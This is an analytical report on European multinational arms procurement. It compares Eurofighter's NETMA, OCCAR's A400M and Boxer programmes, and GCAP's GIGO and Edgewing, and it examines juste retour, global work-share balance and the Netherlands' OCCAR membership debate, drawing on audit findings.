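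Brian Phillipson, a former chief executive of Eurofighter GmbH, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the money mostly stayed within national borders (*Oral evidence*, 9 January 2024). When one government was short of funds, its own companies suffered most, and the government and those companies worked out a national side agreement. This kept one country's funding problem from spreading to the others, but it also gave each company a good reason to deal directly with its own ministry.

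Pairing companies with governments also weakens a state's interest in a low price. Suppose a state pays 20 per cent of the bill and its company does 20 per cent of the work. If Eurofighter GmbH charges €100 million too much and its partner companies share the excess in proportion to their work, the state pays €20 million extra and its own company receives the same amount. The defence ministry is worse off, but the industry ministry may see little harm in the overcharge.

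Eurofighter GmbH had limited authority over the companies that owned it. Claesen, who used to run it, told MPs that its lack of engineering authority was a weakness and that accountability was "diluted". Trevor Taylor of RUSI, a British defence think tank, told them that decisions took so long because a company with an idea had to ask the other companies, and once they agreed, the governments had to ask one another. Phillipson added that all four governments had to ratify some decisions that were formally industry's responsibility. National officials could therefore hold up the programme over unrelated issues.

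Former heads of a company have a reason to blame its customers for delays. But Claesen also criticised the company's own set-up, and the National Audit Office had independently criticised the weak delegation on the government side.

### Airbus and ARTEC

OCCAR's founders hoped for a different type of supplier. The preamble to their treaty (text from Officiële Bekendmakingen) encourages "transnational and truly integrated industrial prime contractors". With one management and one set of accounts, an integrated company can move work between its factories without negotiating with its own shareholders, and it bears the loss if it manages its suppliers badly.

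The A400M was the main attempt to separate government oversight from the manufacturer. In May 2003, OCCAR signed a fixed-price contract with Airbus Military to develop and produce 180 aircraft. Airbus controlled Airbus Military, though Turkish and Belgian companies initially held small stakes. Airbus was supposed to choose its suppliers on commercial grounds, but European governments pressed it to buy the engine from a new European consortium instead of Pratt & Whitney Canada, and it did. When the engine later ran into trouble, Airbus could argue that it had not been entirely free to choose the supplier.

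OCCAR's rules still allow governments to intervene in this way. In exceptional circumstances, the Board of Supervisors can require a prime contractor to use suppliers from a particular participating state, according to the Dutch government's answers to the Tweede Kamer. Whenever it does, the contractor can argue for more money or time.

The Boxer's prime contractor, ARTEC, is a joint venture of KNDS Deutschland and Rheinmetall, which build the vehicles in their own plants. ARTEC's owners are therefore also its main subcontractors, and in this respect it is much closer to Eurofighter GmbH than to Airbus. Finabel's *Joint procurement* reports that in August 2026 OCCAR ordered another 69 Boxers from ARTEC for Germany and the Netherlands.

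ARTEC differs from Eurofighter mainly in how its owners relate to its customers. Both owners are German companies, although KNDS Deutschland belongs to a Franco-German group. Dutch industry takes part through a Rheinmetall subsidiary and other suppliers. The Dutch government told parliament that the Netherlands has many suppliers but relatively few makers of complete weapons. The Netherlands therefore has less reason to protect ARTEC's profits than Spain has to protect those of Airbus Spain, one of only four partner companies in Eurofighter. Germany's position is much the same in both programmes, because German industry does a large share of the work.

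ARTEC also has only two owners that must agree, and they deal with OCCAR's staff, whose posts are not divided among the customers' nationalities as NETMA's directorships are. The two types of prime contractor therefore do differ, but by less than OCCAR's preamble suggests. An agency can deal with a joint venture without giving each owner a government ally, and an integrated company like Airbus can still have several such allies.

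### Where the separation breaks down

Some governments own part of the company their agency has to supervise. France, Germany and Spain hold shares in Airbus, and the Italian state owns about 30 per cent of Leonardo. Suppose Edgewing overcharges Britain, Italy and Japan by €100 million each, and its three owners divide the money equally. Italy's stake in Leonardo would entitle it to about €30 million of that company's €100 million share, ignoring tax, so Italy would lose less than Japan.

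A government that owns no shares in its national company may still promote it because of the jobs it provides. Kington reported that when GCAP's £4.6 billion contract was signed, the British procurement minister, Luke Pollard, said it would support thousands of highly skilled jobs in the UK. Ministers routinely welcome contracts in this way, but a minister who has promised jobs will find it awkward to back the agency if it later wants to cancel the work or move it elsewhere.

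A company that dislikes an agency's decision can also take its complaint to its own ministry. Phillipson told MPs that staff in Eurofighter's joint agencies often came under pressure to follow their national line. In GCAP, British companies and the Ministry of Defence already worked together in a consortium called Team Tempest, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee. Claesen told MPs in January 2024 that industry was "very transparent" with the ministry and was helping to prepare the business case for long-term funding.

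Direct contact between a ministry and a company is proper, since a ministry could hardly plan an aircraft without talking to its designers. But it causes problems when the ministry accepts the company's price or technical argument before the agency sees it, because the agency's staff then have to argue against one of their own governments as well as the company. States could limit this by agreeing that a company's proposal has no official standing until the agency receives it, although no rule would prevent private conversations.

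An agency also needs enough engineers to challenge what a company tells it. Suppose a company quotes €200 million for an upgrade, made up of a million hours of work at €150 an hour and €50 million of materials. An accountant can check the hourly rate against the company's books, but only someone who understands the work can judge whether it should take a million hours. If 10 per cent of those hours are unnecessary, the customer overpays by €15 million.

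In 2024, NETMA's two programmes spent about €24 million for each post at the agency, and many of those posts were not for engineers. BAE Systems alone had more than 1,500 people working on GCAP in January 2024. An agency can have fewer staff than the company because it checks the design rather than producing it, but it needs specialists in the most expensive and risky parts. If it borrows them from national ministries, it also depends on those ministries' willingness to question their own countries' companies.

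An agency has little bargaining power if governments choose the prime contractor before creating it. BAE Systems, Leonardo and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries were already GCAP's national industry leaders on the day ministers signed the treaty, according to BAE Systems' *National industry leaders welcome Italy, Japan and UK Government agreement* (2023). Leonardo's *GCAP’s ISANKE & ICS domain partners welcome three-nation treaty* (2023) shows that the electronics companies were also in place, with Leonardo UK for Britain, Mitsubishi Electric for Japan, and Leonardo and ELT Group for Italy. Claesen told MPs that by late January 2024, before the treaty was in force, the companies were about 70 per cent of the way through negotiating who would do what.

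The governments had practical reasons for this order. Each country had few companies that could lead such work, and those companies needed to start early for the aircraft to be ready by 2035. Industry had already invested £600 million of its own money, which it might not have done without an assured role. Still, the GCAP Agency began its first negotiation with a supplier it could not replace. The agency could withhold or delay work, but a delay would hurt the governments as much as the supplier.

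### What the contract tools need in order to work

A fixed price gives a company a reason to control its costs. The OCCAR Convention says OCCAR should seek "firm or fixed prices" wherever possible. In British usage, a firm price does not change, while a fixed price can follow an agreed inflation index. Both work best when the customer knows what it wants and the company has built something similar before. Otherwise the company has to guess its costs, and it will either add a large margin or risk a loss it cannot bear.

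Governments can lose the benefit of a fixed price by changing their requirements, because each new requirement needs a new price and by then the company has no competitor. Phillipson regarded change and delay as Eurofighter's two biggest problems. In the worst case he described, the four governments could not agree to order the second batch of aircraft on time. The factories had to slow production and then build it up again, and the governments received a very large bill for the disruption. A fixed price for each aircraft would not have protected them, because they had caused the delay.

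Fixed prices also fail if the company expects a rescue. In 2010, the A400M states agreed to new terms and gave the programme more support. Tim Rowntree, a former director of OCCAR, told MPs that the treaty made it easy to continue, because a state would have had to deliberately decide to stop. Rowntree saw this as a strength, and it kept the programme going during a British election year. But a supplier has less to fear from a loss-making contract if it knows that its customers will find it hard to leave.

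Cost audits are most useful when there is no competition. The national authorities of OCCAR's members carry them out, and under the Convention the members are to make every effort to harmonise their methods for calculating prices. Without common methods, German auditors might allow a research expense that French auditors would reject, and the agency could not compare the results. The auditors also need a right to see the books of contractors and subcontractors. Since they normally examine companies in their own country, the other participating states must trust them to be strict with a national champion.

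Even an honest audit shows only what the work cost, which may include the company's inefficiency. If a factory takes 12 hours on a job that should take 10, the records will correctly show 12, and the agency's engineers have to identify the two excess hours.

Under Article 24 of the Convention, competition should generally decide who gets contracts and subcontracts, and under Article 27 OCCAR must publish the criteria before bidding starts. Competition needs at least two capable bidders and a customer willing to choose either of them. OCCAR may restrict bidding to companies in the participating states, for reasons such as security or strengthening European industry. For a complex weapon this may leave only one bidder. The prime contractor can still hold competitions for the parts it buys, even if the governments have already decided who will lead the programme.

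A joint company may not want those competitions. Suppose one of its three equal owners offers to build a wing for €100 million, including €8 million in profit, and an outside supplier offers the same wing for €90 million. Under a fixed-price main contract, choosing the outsider would save the joint company €10 million, or €3.3 million for each owner. The owner that lost the work would also lose its €8 million profit, leaving it €4.7 million worse off, so it would object. The other two would gain, but they may want the same protection for their own work. An independent company would keep the whole €10 million and have no reason to refuse. If the main contract reimbursed costs instead, the joint company would not gain from the saving.

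Acceptance tests let the customer refuse to pay for a weapon that does not work. The contract must specify what the weapon has to do and how to measure its performance, because the parties will argue about a vague requirement after a failure. The participating states also have to apply the same standard, or the company will ask the most lenient of them to accept first.

The agency also has to withhold enough money. If it holds back €20 million until the company corrects a fault, and the correction would cost €30 million, the company may prefer to give up the payment. The agency would need to withhold more than €30 million or have another penalty available. An air force that urgently needs the aircraft may still accept it on a promise of later repairs, which would remove much of the agency's leverage.

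### GIGO: the government side of GCAP

Britain, Italy and Japan decided that one government body should deal with one company. The Ministry of Defence told Parliament that this would avoid both putting one nation in charge of the contract and having to coordinate three national contracts.

GIGO consists of the GCAP Agency and a Steering Committee, which has a rotating chair and the same number of representatives from each state. Under Article 13 of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (2024), the agency negotiates, signs and manages the contracts. It can also buy things that only one or two of the states want, if they ask. This could remove one reason for a ministry to deal separately with its own company.

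The treaty leaves open how much the agency may decide alone. Article 13 allows the governments to define, in a further arrangement, which contracts need the Steering Committee's prior approval. The agency can handle ordinary changes itself if the list covers only the largest contracts, but if it covers almost everything, the agency will have to wait for three governments, much as NETMA waits for four.

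The treaty also has no general voting rule. Article 7 leaves the committee's decision process to a separate arrangement between the governments. The treaty requires unanimity to create subordinate committees, open membership negotiations with another state, admit a new member, amend the treaty or dissolve the organisation. On other matters, including the budget and the election of the chief executive, the governments could choose unanimity or let two states outvote the third. OCCAR's treaty, by contrast, makes unanimity the default.

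The choice between unanimity and majority voting matters mainly for routine decisions that need no new money. If each of three states is 95 per cent likely to support a proposal, independently of the others, requiring two votes instead of three raises the chance of approval from 86 to 99 per cent.

GIGO's staffing rules combine features of NETMA and OCCAR. As at NETMA, people of different nationalities hold the leading posts. GIGO's chief executive and directors must be nationals of different states, under a mechanism that keeps a balance between them. As in OCCAR's treaty, the governments promise not to influence the staff in their duties. But government officials must make up most of the staff and hold the key positions, so many of the people who negotiate with the companies will probably return to a ministry that looks after the interests of a national company. The agency may also hire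 outside specialists, including people from other countries, for as long as it needs them, which could help with the shortage of engineers if the governments pay for enough of them.

The treaty has no counterpart to OCCAR's articles on competition, fixed prices and cost audits, and it leaves GIGO's purchasing rules to a further arrangement. National auditors may examine the agency's documents on activities in which their state takes part, but this gives them no right to inspect a company's books. A dispute that a contract's own procedures cannot resolve goes to a conciliation committee, which the Steering Committee sets up with members from all three states. Because these states are both the customers and the companies' home governments, the committee may prefer a quiet settlement to a strict reading of the contract. Contracts must also include an arbitration clause whenever possible.

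### Edgewing and the contracts so far

BAE Systems, Leonardo and Japan's JAIEC launched Edgewing in June 2025, and each owns a third of it. According to Edgewing (2025), the company is accountable for designing and developing the aircraft and will remain its design authority, responsible for the design and any changes to it, throughout the aircraft's life. Claesen, who became the first chair of Edgewing's board, had told MPs that the joint company would have more authority than Eurofighter GmbH, and more staff of its own instead of people spread across the owners. Forecast International's *Industry Partners Establish Edgewing as GCAP Design Authority* (2025) reports that Edgewing's first chief executive, Marco Zoff, came from Leonardo and that governance will rotate among the shareholders.

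These changes address the weak engineering authority of Eurofighter GmbH, but they do not make Edgewing independent of its owners. Edgewing will subcontract manufacture and final assembly to BAE Systems, Leonardo, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and other suppliers, according to Leonardo's *Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) marks major milestone* (2025). Its managers may therefore have to reject a high price or poor work from a company represented on Edgewing's board. Each state also still has a national company in the venture, as in Eurofighter.

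Taylor told MPs that GCAP's structure looked much like Eurofighter's from the outside, with one international organisation and one international company, but that both would have greater powers. Phillipson thought these powers mattered more than the number of partners. If so, the unpublished details of who can approve what will probably affect GCAP more than its formal structure.

The contracts came slowly, and in September 2025 the governments were still working to conclude the first international one, according to Pollard's *Global Combat Air Programme* (2025). The GCAP Agency awarded its first joint contract, the £686 million stop-gap, in spring 2026, according to MTDCNC's *Edgewing Secures £686M Contract for Next-Gen Aircraft* (2026). The £4.6 billion contract followed in July and runs for 18 months, at an average of about £256 million a month. It covers the rest of the concept and assessment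 phase and further detailed design, but not production.

Rowntree, who was also advising on GCAP, argued in 2024 that its treaty would protect it from political changes, because governments find it hard to back away from a treaty obligation. Britain did stay in, and in 2026 it committed £8.6 billion over four years, more than the expected £6 billion. But the money was approved late despite the treaty. The treaty obliges the states to fund GIGO but doesn't fix an amount, and GIGO's budget is annual, so a government can honour the treaty and still delay a contract.

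Edgewing has since begun to place its own contracts. In September 2026 it awarded an 18-month contract for sensors and communications to G2E, a consortium of the three countries' electronics companies, according to WebWire's *GCAP Electronics Evolution receives contract to deliver sensing and communications capability*. The GCAP Agency's contract with Edgewing will run out around the beginning of 2028. The agency will then have to agree on a price for the next stage with Edgewing, which by then will know far more about the design than anybody else.

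## Dividing the work: national shares and OCCAR's global balance

Governments that share the cost of a weapon also have to share out the work of building it. The traditional rule is *juste retour*, French for "fair return", which matches each country's work share to its cost share in every programme. The Dutch government calls this "costshare is workshare" and, in a memorandum to the Tweede Kamer, describes it as the usual principle in international weapons projects. OCCAR's founders gave up *juste retour* in their treaty because they wanted European arms companies to become more competitive.

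### What the rule costs

Suppose State A pays 50 per cent of a programme, State B 30 per cent and State C 20 per cent. Companies in A already have contracts worth €50 million, those in B €30 million and those in C only €8 million. The prime contractor still has to order a gearbox. A company in A offers it for €9 million and a company in C for €12 million.

| | Gearbox from A | Gearbox from C |
|---|---|---|
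| Total cost | €97 million | €100 million |
| Work in A | €59 million (61%) | €50 million (50%) |
| Work in B | €30 million (31%) | €30 million (30%) |
| Work in C | €8 million (8%) | €20 million (20%) |

A's company makes the cheaper offer, but A already has its full share of the work, so under *juste retour* the order goes to C. This adds €3 million to the programme's cost, of which A pays €1.5 million, B €0.9 million and C €0.6 million.

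The rule can also raise the price. If the company in C knows that no company in A or B can win the order, it has little reason to offer its lowest price. Since states measure work by value, an expensive gearbox also fills more of C's share than a cheap one, even though C's engineers do the same work.

In November 2001, the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that rigidly demanding an exact division of work was bad for the product, the timetable and the cost. This is plausible, because a company chosen for its nationality may have less experience or less free capacity than its rival.

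### Why a government may want it anyway

State C pays €0.6 million more and gets €12 million of extra work at home. If the workers would otherwise have been idle, C's treasury breaks even once a twentieth of that money comes back as tax. A and B are worse off, because together they pay €2.4 million extra and A also loses an order. But if C would otherwise leave the programme, A and B would have to replace its contribution of more than €19 million, so they may consider the €2.4 million well spent.

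*Juste retour* also lets a government tell its parliament, before committing the money, how much work the country's companies will get. Under open competition, the government cannot know this in advance.

Fixed national shares matter most to countries like the Netherlands, whose companies are mostly suppliers. According to the Dutch government's 2026 answers to the Tweede Kamer, the large manufacturers in France and Germany often buy from smaller companies in their own country and do not know the Dutch ones. A Dutch supplier can therefore lose an order that it would have won on price and quality. A fixed national share forces the prime contractor to look for Dutch suppliers.

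### Competition first, balance later

Under Article 5 of the OCCAR Convention (reproduced in Officiële Bekendmakingen), the members give up calculating *juste retour* "on a programme-by-programme basis" and aim instead for global balance, an overall balance between payments and work across many programmes and years. Under Article 25, contracts open to competition generally go to the most competitive offer, whatever each state has paid.

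The gearbox would then come from A, and the programme would cost €97 million. C would pay €19.4 million and receive €8 million of work. If C later paid €20 million towards another programme in which its companies won €31 million of work, it would have paid €39.4 million and received €39 million overall, which is close to balance.

The Dutch government said in 2001 that competition would decide who got the contracts, that the distribution among countries would be a secondary factor, and that guarantees had no place in such a system. It still expected global balance to eventually have much the same effect as *juste retour*, without distorting competition.

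For that to happen, C's companies have to win enough work elsewhere. A gearbox factory that loses its only order may have closed by the time the next programme starts, and C's balance will be just as good if the later work goes to a software company. Global balance therefore protects a country's total work better than it protects any particular factory.

Global balance also requires a reasonable number of programmes, as members of the green party GroenLinks pointed out in Tweede Kamer's *Verslag* (2001), the defence committee's report on the Dutch bill to join OCCAR. OCCAR now manages 24 projects. The GroenLinks members also said that balance would be harder to achieve if the participants in a programme restricted bidding to their own companies.

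The government replied that participants would rarely do so. It added that the restriction would be part of the proposal to assign the programme to OCCAR, and the Board of Supervisors then had to approve such proposals unanimously. This second assurance is now much weaker, because the Board has been able to assign programmes by weighted vote since 2017. The Netherlands will therefore need an ally to block a proposal that excludes its companies.

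The members also had to decide how far down the supply chain to count work. Suppose a German company receives a €20 million subcontract and spends €5 million of it on Dutch parts. If OCCAR counts only the subcontract, Germany has €20 million of work and the Netherlands has none; if it also counts the next level down, Germany has €15 million and the Netherlands €5 million. The members had not settled this in 2001, although for a country whose companies are mostly lower-level suppliers, the choice could determine whether OCCAR recorded a shortage of work.

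### How the Board can correct an imbalance

Annex III of the Convention set thresholds for the first three years, from January 2001 to January 2004. The Board had to take "appropriate actions" if a state's industry received orders worth less than 66 per cent of what the state paid. This test applied to a whole programme, to one phase of it or to a major part of the weapon. The Board also had to act if the imbalance across all programmes exceeded 4 per cent. The annex gave no method for calculating this imbalance.

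State C, with €8 million of work in return for €19.4 million, would have had a return of 41 per cent and could have demanded action. With €12.8 million of work, it would have reached the threshold, well short of a full return. The founders apparently wanted to address large shortfalls and otherwise let competition decide who got the work.

After three years the members had to examine whether they could repeal the procedure. The Dutch memorandum says that the procedure has ended and that the annex is no longer relevant. The Convention sets no replacement figures, so a state that thinks it has too little work cannot cite a treaty threshold at which the Board must help.

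It can still complain. The Board then considers whether to act, and in exceptional circumstances it can require a prime contractor to use suppliers from a particular state. In the example, it could make the prime contractor buy the next gearbox from C for €12 million. This would add back the €3 million that OCCAR saved by choosing the cheaper offer. So global balance is cheaper than *juste retour* only if the Board rarely has to enforce it.

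In one place, the Dutch government's answers limit this power to suppliers from states that take part in the project, but elsewhere they mention any OCCAR member. The Netherlands will join only some of OCCAR's projects, so the Board could do less for it under the narrower version.

According to the 2001 answers, the Board must agree unanimously that an imbalance needs correcting. This is presumably still the rule, because the current list of matters for weighted voting does not mention such findings. A state whose companies have received more than their share could then veto the finding. The state short of work would have to press the others by other means, for instance by refusing to approve OCCAR's annual budget or by staying out of the next programme.

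The Dutch government gave parliament no example of the Board using its power over a prime contractor. Either the balance has been good enough without it, or the members have found it too hard to agree on a correction.

### The Boxer programme kept national shares

OCCAR has managed some programmes in which the participants divided the work by *juste retour*, although its treaty renounces the principle. Programmes it was already running in 2001 kept the agreements their participants had made earlier. For the Boxer armoured vehicle, Germany and the Netherlands agreed in advance that each was entitled to a share of the work equal to its share of the value of the orders.

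The Netherlands had good reason to insist on getting its return from the Boxer itself. It was a partner in the programme but not a member of OCCAR, so it had no claim to compensation through OCCAR's other programmes.

The Dutch defence ministry's final evaluation covered the country's first 200 vehicles. According to the government's summary, ARTEC, the prime contractor, eventually compensated Dutch industry for more than 100 per cent of the initial contract value. The companies involved included DSM, Sensata, Neways and a foundry in Doesburg. The evaluation found that the arrangement had helped Dutch companies take part and build up capacity.

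The figure compares the business Dutch companies received over the years with the value of the Dutch part of the initial contract. It does not mean that they built the Dutch vehicles by themselves. If the Dutch part had been worth €500 million, for example, they would have received somewhat more than €500 million of business. The government did not explain how the total exceeded the contract, but some of the business may have come from later orders or from Boxers for other countries, such as Australia and Lithuania.

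The Boxer is therefore good evidence that a fixed work share can give a small state the work it was promised, but it is not evidence about global balance. Staying within budget does not show that the rule added little cost, because the budget presumably already allowed for the division of work. To measure that cost, one would need to know what the same vehicles would have cost with freely chosen suppliers.

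The other two OCCAR projects with Dutch participation, on naval sensor data and hypersonic missiles, have had a similar result so far. The government says that the Dutch share of the work is proportional to the Dutch share of the funding. But the European Commission chose the groups of companies for both projects, so OCCAR's competitions did not produce this result.

### Reports that outsiders cannot see

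OCCAR regularly gives its members confidential reports on the global balance. In 2026, politicians from the Dutch nationalist party PVV asked how much of the value of OCCAR's contracts had gone to companies in each country. The Dutch government could not tell them because it was not yet a member and did not have the reports, which OCCAR does not compile for partner countries. It was therefore asking parliament to approve membership without figures showing that global balance had worked for the existing members.

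The government defended the secrecy by saying that the data are commercially sensitive and that confidentiality keeps competition fair. This is a good reason to withhold prices in individual contracts, but a weaker one for withholding a country's total over five or ten years. Even that total, however, might reveal a company's sales if the country has only one or two suppliers.

Several parties asked whether parliament could at least see the reports in confidence. In an internal note, the Dutch defence ministry advised the minister that this would need every OCCAR member's consent (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026). The government promised to raise the matter with its partners after joining, and suggested that they might share the Dutch figures in a more general form.

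National auditors can probably check the global balance only in part. They may examine documents on the operation of OCCAR's Central Office, which might include the balance reports. But they may see programme files only for programmes in which their own country takes part, so they could not check all the figures behind a report. Outsiders can check whether the members have published rules for global balance, but not whether payments and work have been roughly equal.

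### Why the Netherlands stayed out in 2002

The Dutch government announced in 1997 that it intended to join OCCAR, and it sent parliament a bill in 2001. Most of the objections in the defence committee's report that June concerned Dutch industry:

- The right-wing liberal VVD was surprised at how easily the government was giving up proportional work shares, and feared that the Netherlands would come off worst because prime contractors choose their own suppliers.
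- The Christian Democratic CDA asked whether anyone had given guarantees and how the Netherlands could enforce a fair share. It wanted to know whether some form of *juste retour* could survive.
- The progressive liberal D66 said that the Netherlands would never supply a prime contractor and would always depend on the choices of others.
- The Labour party, PvdA, worried that smaller countries would skip many projects, and asked whether OCCAR could make this up to them later.

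The industry association, NIID, was less hostile. It accepted that OCCAR could run projects more efficiently, but was concerned that its companies would get less work than under the traditional rule.

The government answered that prime contractors had also chosen their own suppliers under *juste retour*. It did not share the concern about Dutch companies "in so far as" they were competitive enough.

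In October 2002 the government asked parliament to stop work on the bill. Its letter, Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2002), says that the government wanted more countries to join OCCAR and needed to consult Dutch industry, whose views were still unclear. The letter does not mention global balance. According to the blunter 2026 memorandum, several parties had doubted that joining OCCAR, with its pursuit of global balance, would turn out well for Dutch companies. The committee's questions from 2001 support this account.

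### Why it changed its mind

The government resumed the procedure in 2023. The Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (2026), which withdrew the old bill, attributes the resumption to the worsening security situation and the importance of European defence cooperation.

The government argued that the old worry about industry arose in different circumstances. In 2002 defence budgets were shrinking, and the government was trying to keep existing companies in business. Now budgets are rising, and companies with plenty of work have less to fear from losing one order. At their 2025 summit in The Hague, the NATO allies agreed to raise defence spending to 3.5 per cent of GDP.

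This explains why the risk seems more bearable, but a larger total can still be divided unfairly. The PVV asked what would stop French, German, Italian and British companies from crowding out Dutch ones, and cited the quarrels over FCAS, the abandoned Franco-German fighter. D66 was concerned about losing a requirement that the Netherlands applies elsewhere. When the Dutch defence ministry buys something abroad for €5 million or more, the foreign supplier must normally do business or share knowledge with Dutch companies or research institutes. OCCAR contracts are exempt.

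The Dutch government's main answer was that membership would introduce Dutch suppliers to foreign manufacturers. It cited the new Orka-class submarines, whose French builder, Naval Group, had come to value Dutch companies once it knew them. But the submarines are not an OCCAR project, and the government had negotiated an industrial cooperation agreement with Naval Group to bring those companies in. In OCCAR, Dutch companies will get earlier information and a chance to present themselves, but no such agreement.

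JA21, a conservative party, asked how private Dutch companies could compete fairly with state-supported foreign rivals. The government replied that OCCAR gives all members the same information about upcoming contracts and encourages prime contractors to hold competitions for subcontracts. These measures do not remove the rivals' state support. When the PVV asked what share of Dutch payments would return to Dutch companies, the government cited the principle of global balance and said its expectations were positive, but it set no target.

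## Cost and schedule under each agency: what auditors and governments found

The Dutch government also told parliament little about whether OCCAR delivers on time and within budget. The PVV had asked about every current project, but the government's July 2026 answers to the Tweede Kamer covered only the three in which the Netherlands takes part and left out the other 21. Two of the three were still at the study stage.

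In 2001, Britain's National Audit Office recommended that Britain and its partners develop performance measures for OCCAR to show whether it did better on cost and time than other arrangements. The office suggested five measures, but the Dutch answer 25 years later cited none of them.

Any comparison of results therefore has to rely on national audits and government statements, which cover different years and mostly describe a programme from one country's side. The main source for Eurofighter is the National Audit Office's 2011 report. For OCCAR, it is *La coopération européenne en matière d'armement* (2018), a study of six joint programmes by France's public auditor, the Cour des comptes.

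| Programme | Agency | Measured from | Cost | Delivery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter (British aircraft) | NETMA | Approvals of 1987 and 1996 | Up £3.5 billion in total and 75% per aircraft | 54 months late | National Audit Office, 2011 |
| A400M | OCCAR | Contract of May 2003 | States agreed to pay €2 billion more and to advance another €1.5 billion | First French deliveries moved from October 2009 to 2013 | Cour des comptes, 2018 |
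| Boxer (first 200 Dutch vehicles) | OCCAR | Order of 2006 | Within budget | A few years late, last vehicle in 2020 | Tweede Kamer, 2026 |

These figures measure different things. The British figures start with the development of a new aircraft in the 1980s. The Dutch figures start with an order in 2006, although OCCAR had taken over the vehicle that became the Boxer at the beginning of its development, in December 1999. If the Dutch evaluation covers only the order, it leaves out any earlier problems. The A400M figures show what the states agreed to pay, but Airbus bore most of the loss.

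### Eurofighter under NETMA

Britain's development costs for Eurofighter more than doubled from the sum approved in 1987, to £6.7 billion. Production cost £13.5 billion, within the 1996 approval, but that approval was for 232 aircraft and Britain bought 160. In total, Britain paid about a fifth more for almost a third fewer aircraft, which raised the cost of each from roughly £72 million to £126 million.

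The auditors divided the £3.5 billion increase into three parts:

- £2.2 billion came largely from inefficient joint management and contracting, obligations to the partners, and difficult technology. Rigid work-sharing rules made the technical problems worse.
- About £1 billion consisted largely of cost-of-capital charges, an accounting charge for money tied up in the project, which grew mainly because of the delays.
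- £332 million paid for changes to the aircraft as military needs changed.

According to the National Audit Office, the causes of the £2.2 billion were too closely linked to cost separately. Joint management therefore directly added at most that amount, and possibly much less.

The auditors could be more precise about time. Britain's defence ministry attributed 22 of the 54 months of delay to problems with the collaborative arrangements. It blamed the other 32 on the technology and, again, partly on the work-sharing rules. If every month of delay added equally to the cost-of-capital charges, the 22 months would account for about £0.4 billion of them.

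Part of Eurofighter's overrun reflects a 1996 estimate that was too low. Consultants compared the aircraft's production cost with the trend for similar aircraft and found it normal. A ministry that wants a programme approved has a reason to accept a low estimate, whether or not a joint agency manages it.

Many of the management problems were older than NETMA. Early in development, decisions passed through four levels and some 50 committees, and the states sought consensus at every level. When the governments created NETMA in 1996, they reviewed these committees and revised the agency's charter to speed up decisions. The new agency introduced performance reports and risk management. But in 2011 the auditors wrote that their 1995 criticism of the management was still valid.

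The reforms left the important decisions with the four governments. NETMA could prepare those decisions sooner but could not make them, so the auditors' criticism applies more to the rules it worked under than to its staff.

The governments also wanted different things from the aircraft. The RAF flew its Eurofighters for 10,000 hours in 2008–09, while none of the three partner air forces reached 4,000. The auditors saw such differences as one reason joint upgrades took so long. Britain asked industry for a four-nation ground-attack upgrade in April 2005 and expected the first part in June 2012, 86 months later. Industry took a year to produce an acceptable proposal, and all four states had to agree on the use of test aircraft and equipment. Britain upgraded its older aircraft on its own in 49 months.

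The joint upgrade was a larger job than the British one, with a forecast cost of £445 million, almost four times as much. The 37-month difference therefore does not measure how much time unanimity added.

Within the same programme, Britain had its own contracts with BAE Systems to maintain the aircraft and with Rolls-Royce to maintain the engines, and both companies largely met their targets. Some of the four-nation contracts for spares and repairs did worse. Parts ran short, repairs took a long time, and the RAF took components out of some aircraft to keep others flying. This contributed to a 13 per cent shortfall in flying hours in 2009–10. Between November 2009 and August 2010, only about 15 per cent of pilots had enough training hours for anything beyond air defence.

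The national and joint contracts covered different work, and supplying parts from factories in four countries may be harder than maintaining aircraft at a British base. But the auditors thought the joint arrangements themselves needed to change. The ministry was aiming to halve the cost and time of future upgrades.

### NH90 under NAHEMA

France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands agreed in 1991 to build the NH90 helicopter together. By 2018, 13 states had ordered 531 NH90s. The Cour des comptes counts the exports and the shared development costs as successes, but also reports many delays and many versions.

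NAHEMA could hardly act without the consent of every participating state. This weakness was clearest when the naval version ran into development problems in the 2000s. According to the French auditors, the problems were overcome only after France and Germany intervened directly with the manufacturer, and for a time the two governments stopped paying.

The original fault was in the engineering. But withholding money from a supplier that has not delivered is a normal part of managing a contract, and here two customers had to do it themselves. The episode also shows that large customers can put pressure on a company without a unanimous vote, though a small customer that stopped paying would have worried the manufacturer much less.

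The French auditors report that NAHEMA has a reputation for being more rigid than OCCAR. It divides its posts among the member states and makes decisions unanimously. The auditors call the unanimity requirement cumbersome, especially because Germany needs its parliament's approval. France's procurement agency wanted a rule that would let willing states go ahead without the others, for instance on a version for special forces.

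But the German parliament would be just as slow under another agency. Its budget committee has to approve defence contracts worth more than €25 million. The German defence ministry (BMVg) says the committee approved 55 such proposals in 2023, worth €47.7 billion. A joint agency could avoid this step only for smaller contracts, and few contracts for a new helicopter fall below the threshold.

The governments also chose the number of versions, and an agency whose members all have a veto would struggle to refuse one. Germany alone had a transport helicopter, a naval one called Sea Lion and another for frigates, and BMVg's *15. Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung zu Rüstungsangelegenheiten Teil 1* (2022) treats the three as separate projects. Each version needs some separate design and testing, so the states lose part of the saving they expected from a common helicopter.

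Public information on the NH90 has become harder to find. The German ministry dropped the helicopter from its armaments report in 2024, saying the state of the project no longer required its inclusion. Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2026), a German group that campaigns against militarisation, says the ministry has since abolished these reports, giving the need to cut bureaucracy as its reason. The reports had long been one of the main public sources on delays to German weapons, including Eurofighter and the A400M.

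### The A400M under OCCAR

The A400M had several advantages over older joint programmes. Seven states agreed on a common basic aircraft, to which each could add optional equipment. A single manufacturer worked under one fixed-price contract and accepted all the risks of development and production. The Cour des comptes considered it the most harmonised of the programmes it had studied.

The contract was too ambitious, allowing 77 months from signature to first delivery for an aircraft that had to carry heavy loads over long distances, drop them into combat zones and refuel other aircraft in flight. Some requirements were also vague. In 2017 the parties were still arguing about matters such as the permitted dimensions of pallets dropped by parachute.

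By 2009 the aircraft was so late that the states had the right to cancel the whole contract, but they renegotiated it. The amendment, signed in 2011, increased their development payments by €2 billion and gave Airbus €1.5 billion in repayable advances. Airbus still expected to lose more than €3 billion, and by the end of 2016 it had raised that estimate to about €6.9 billion. Even if Airbus never repaid the advances, the states would have contributed only about half that amount.

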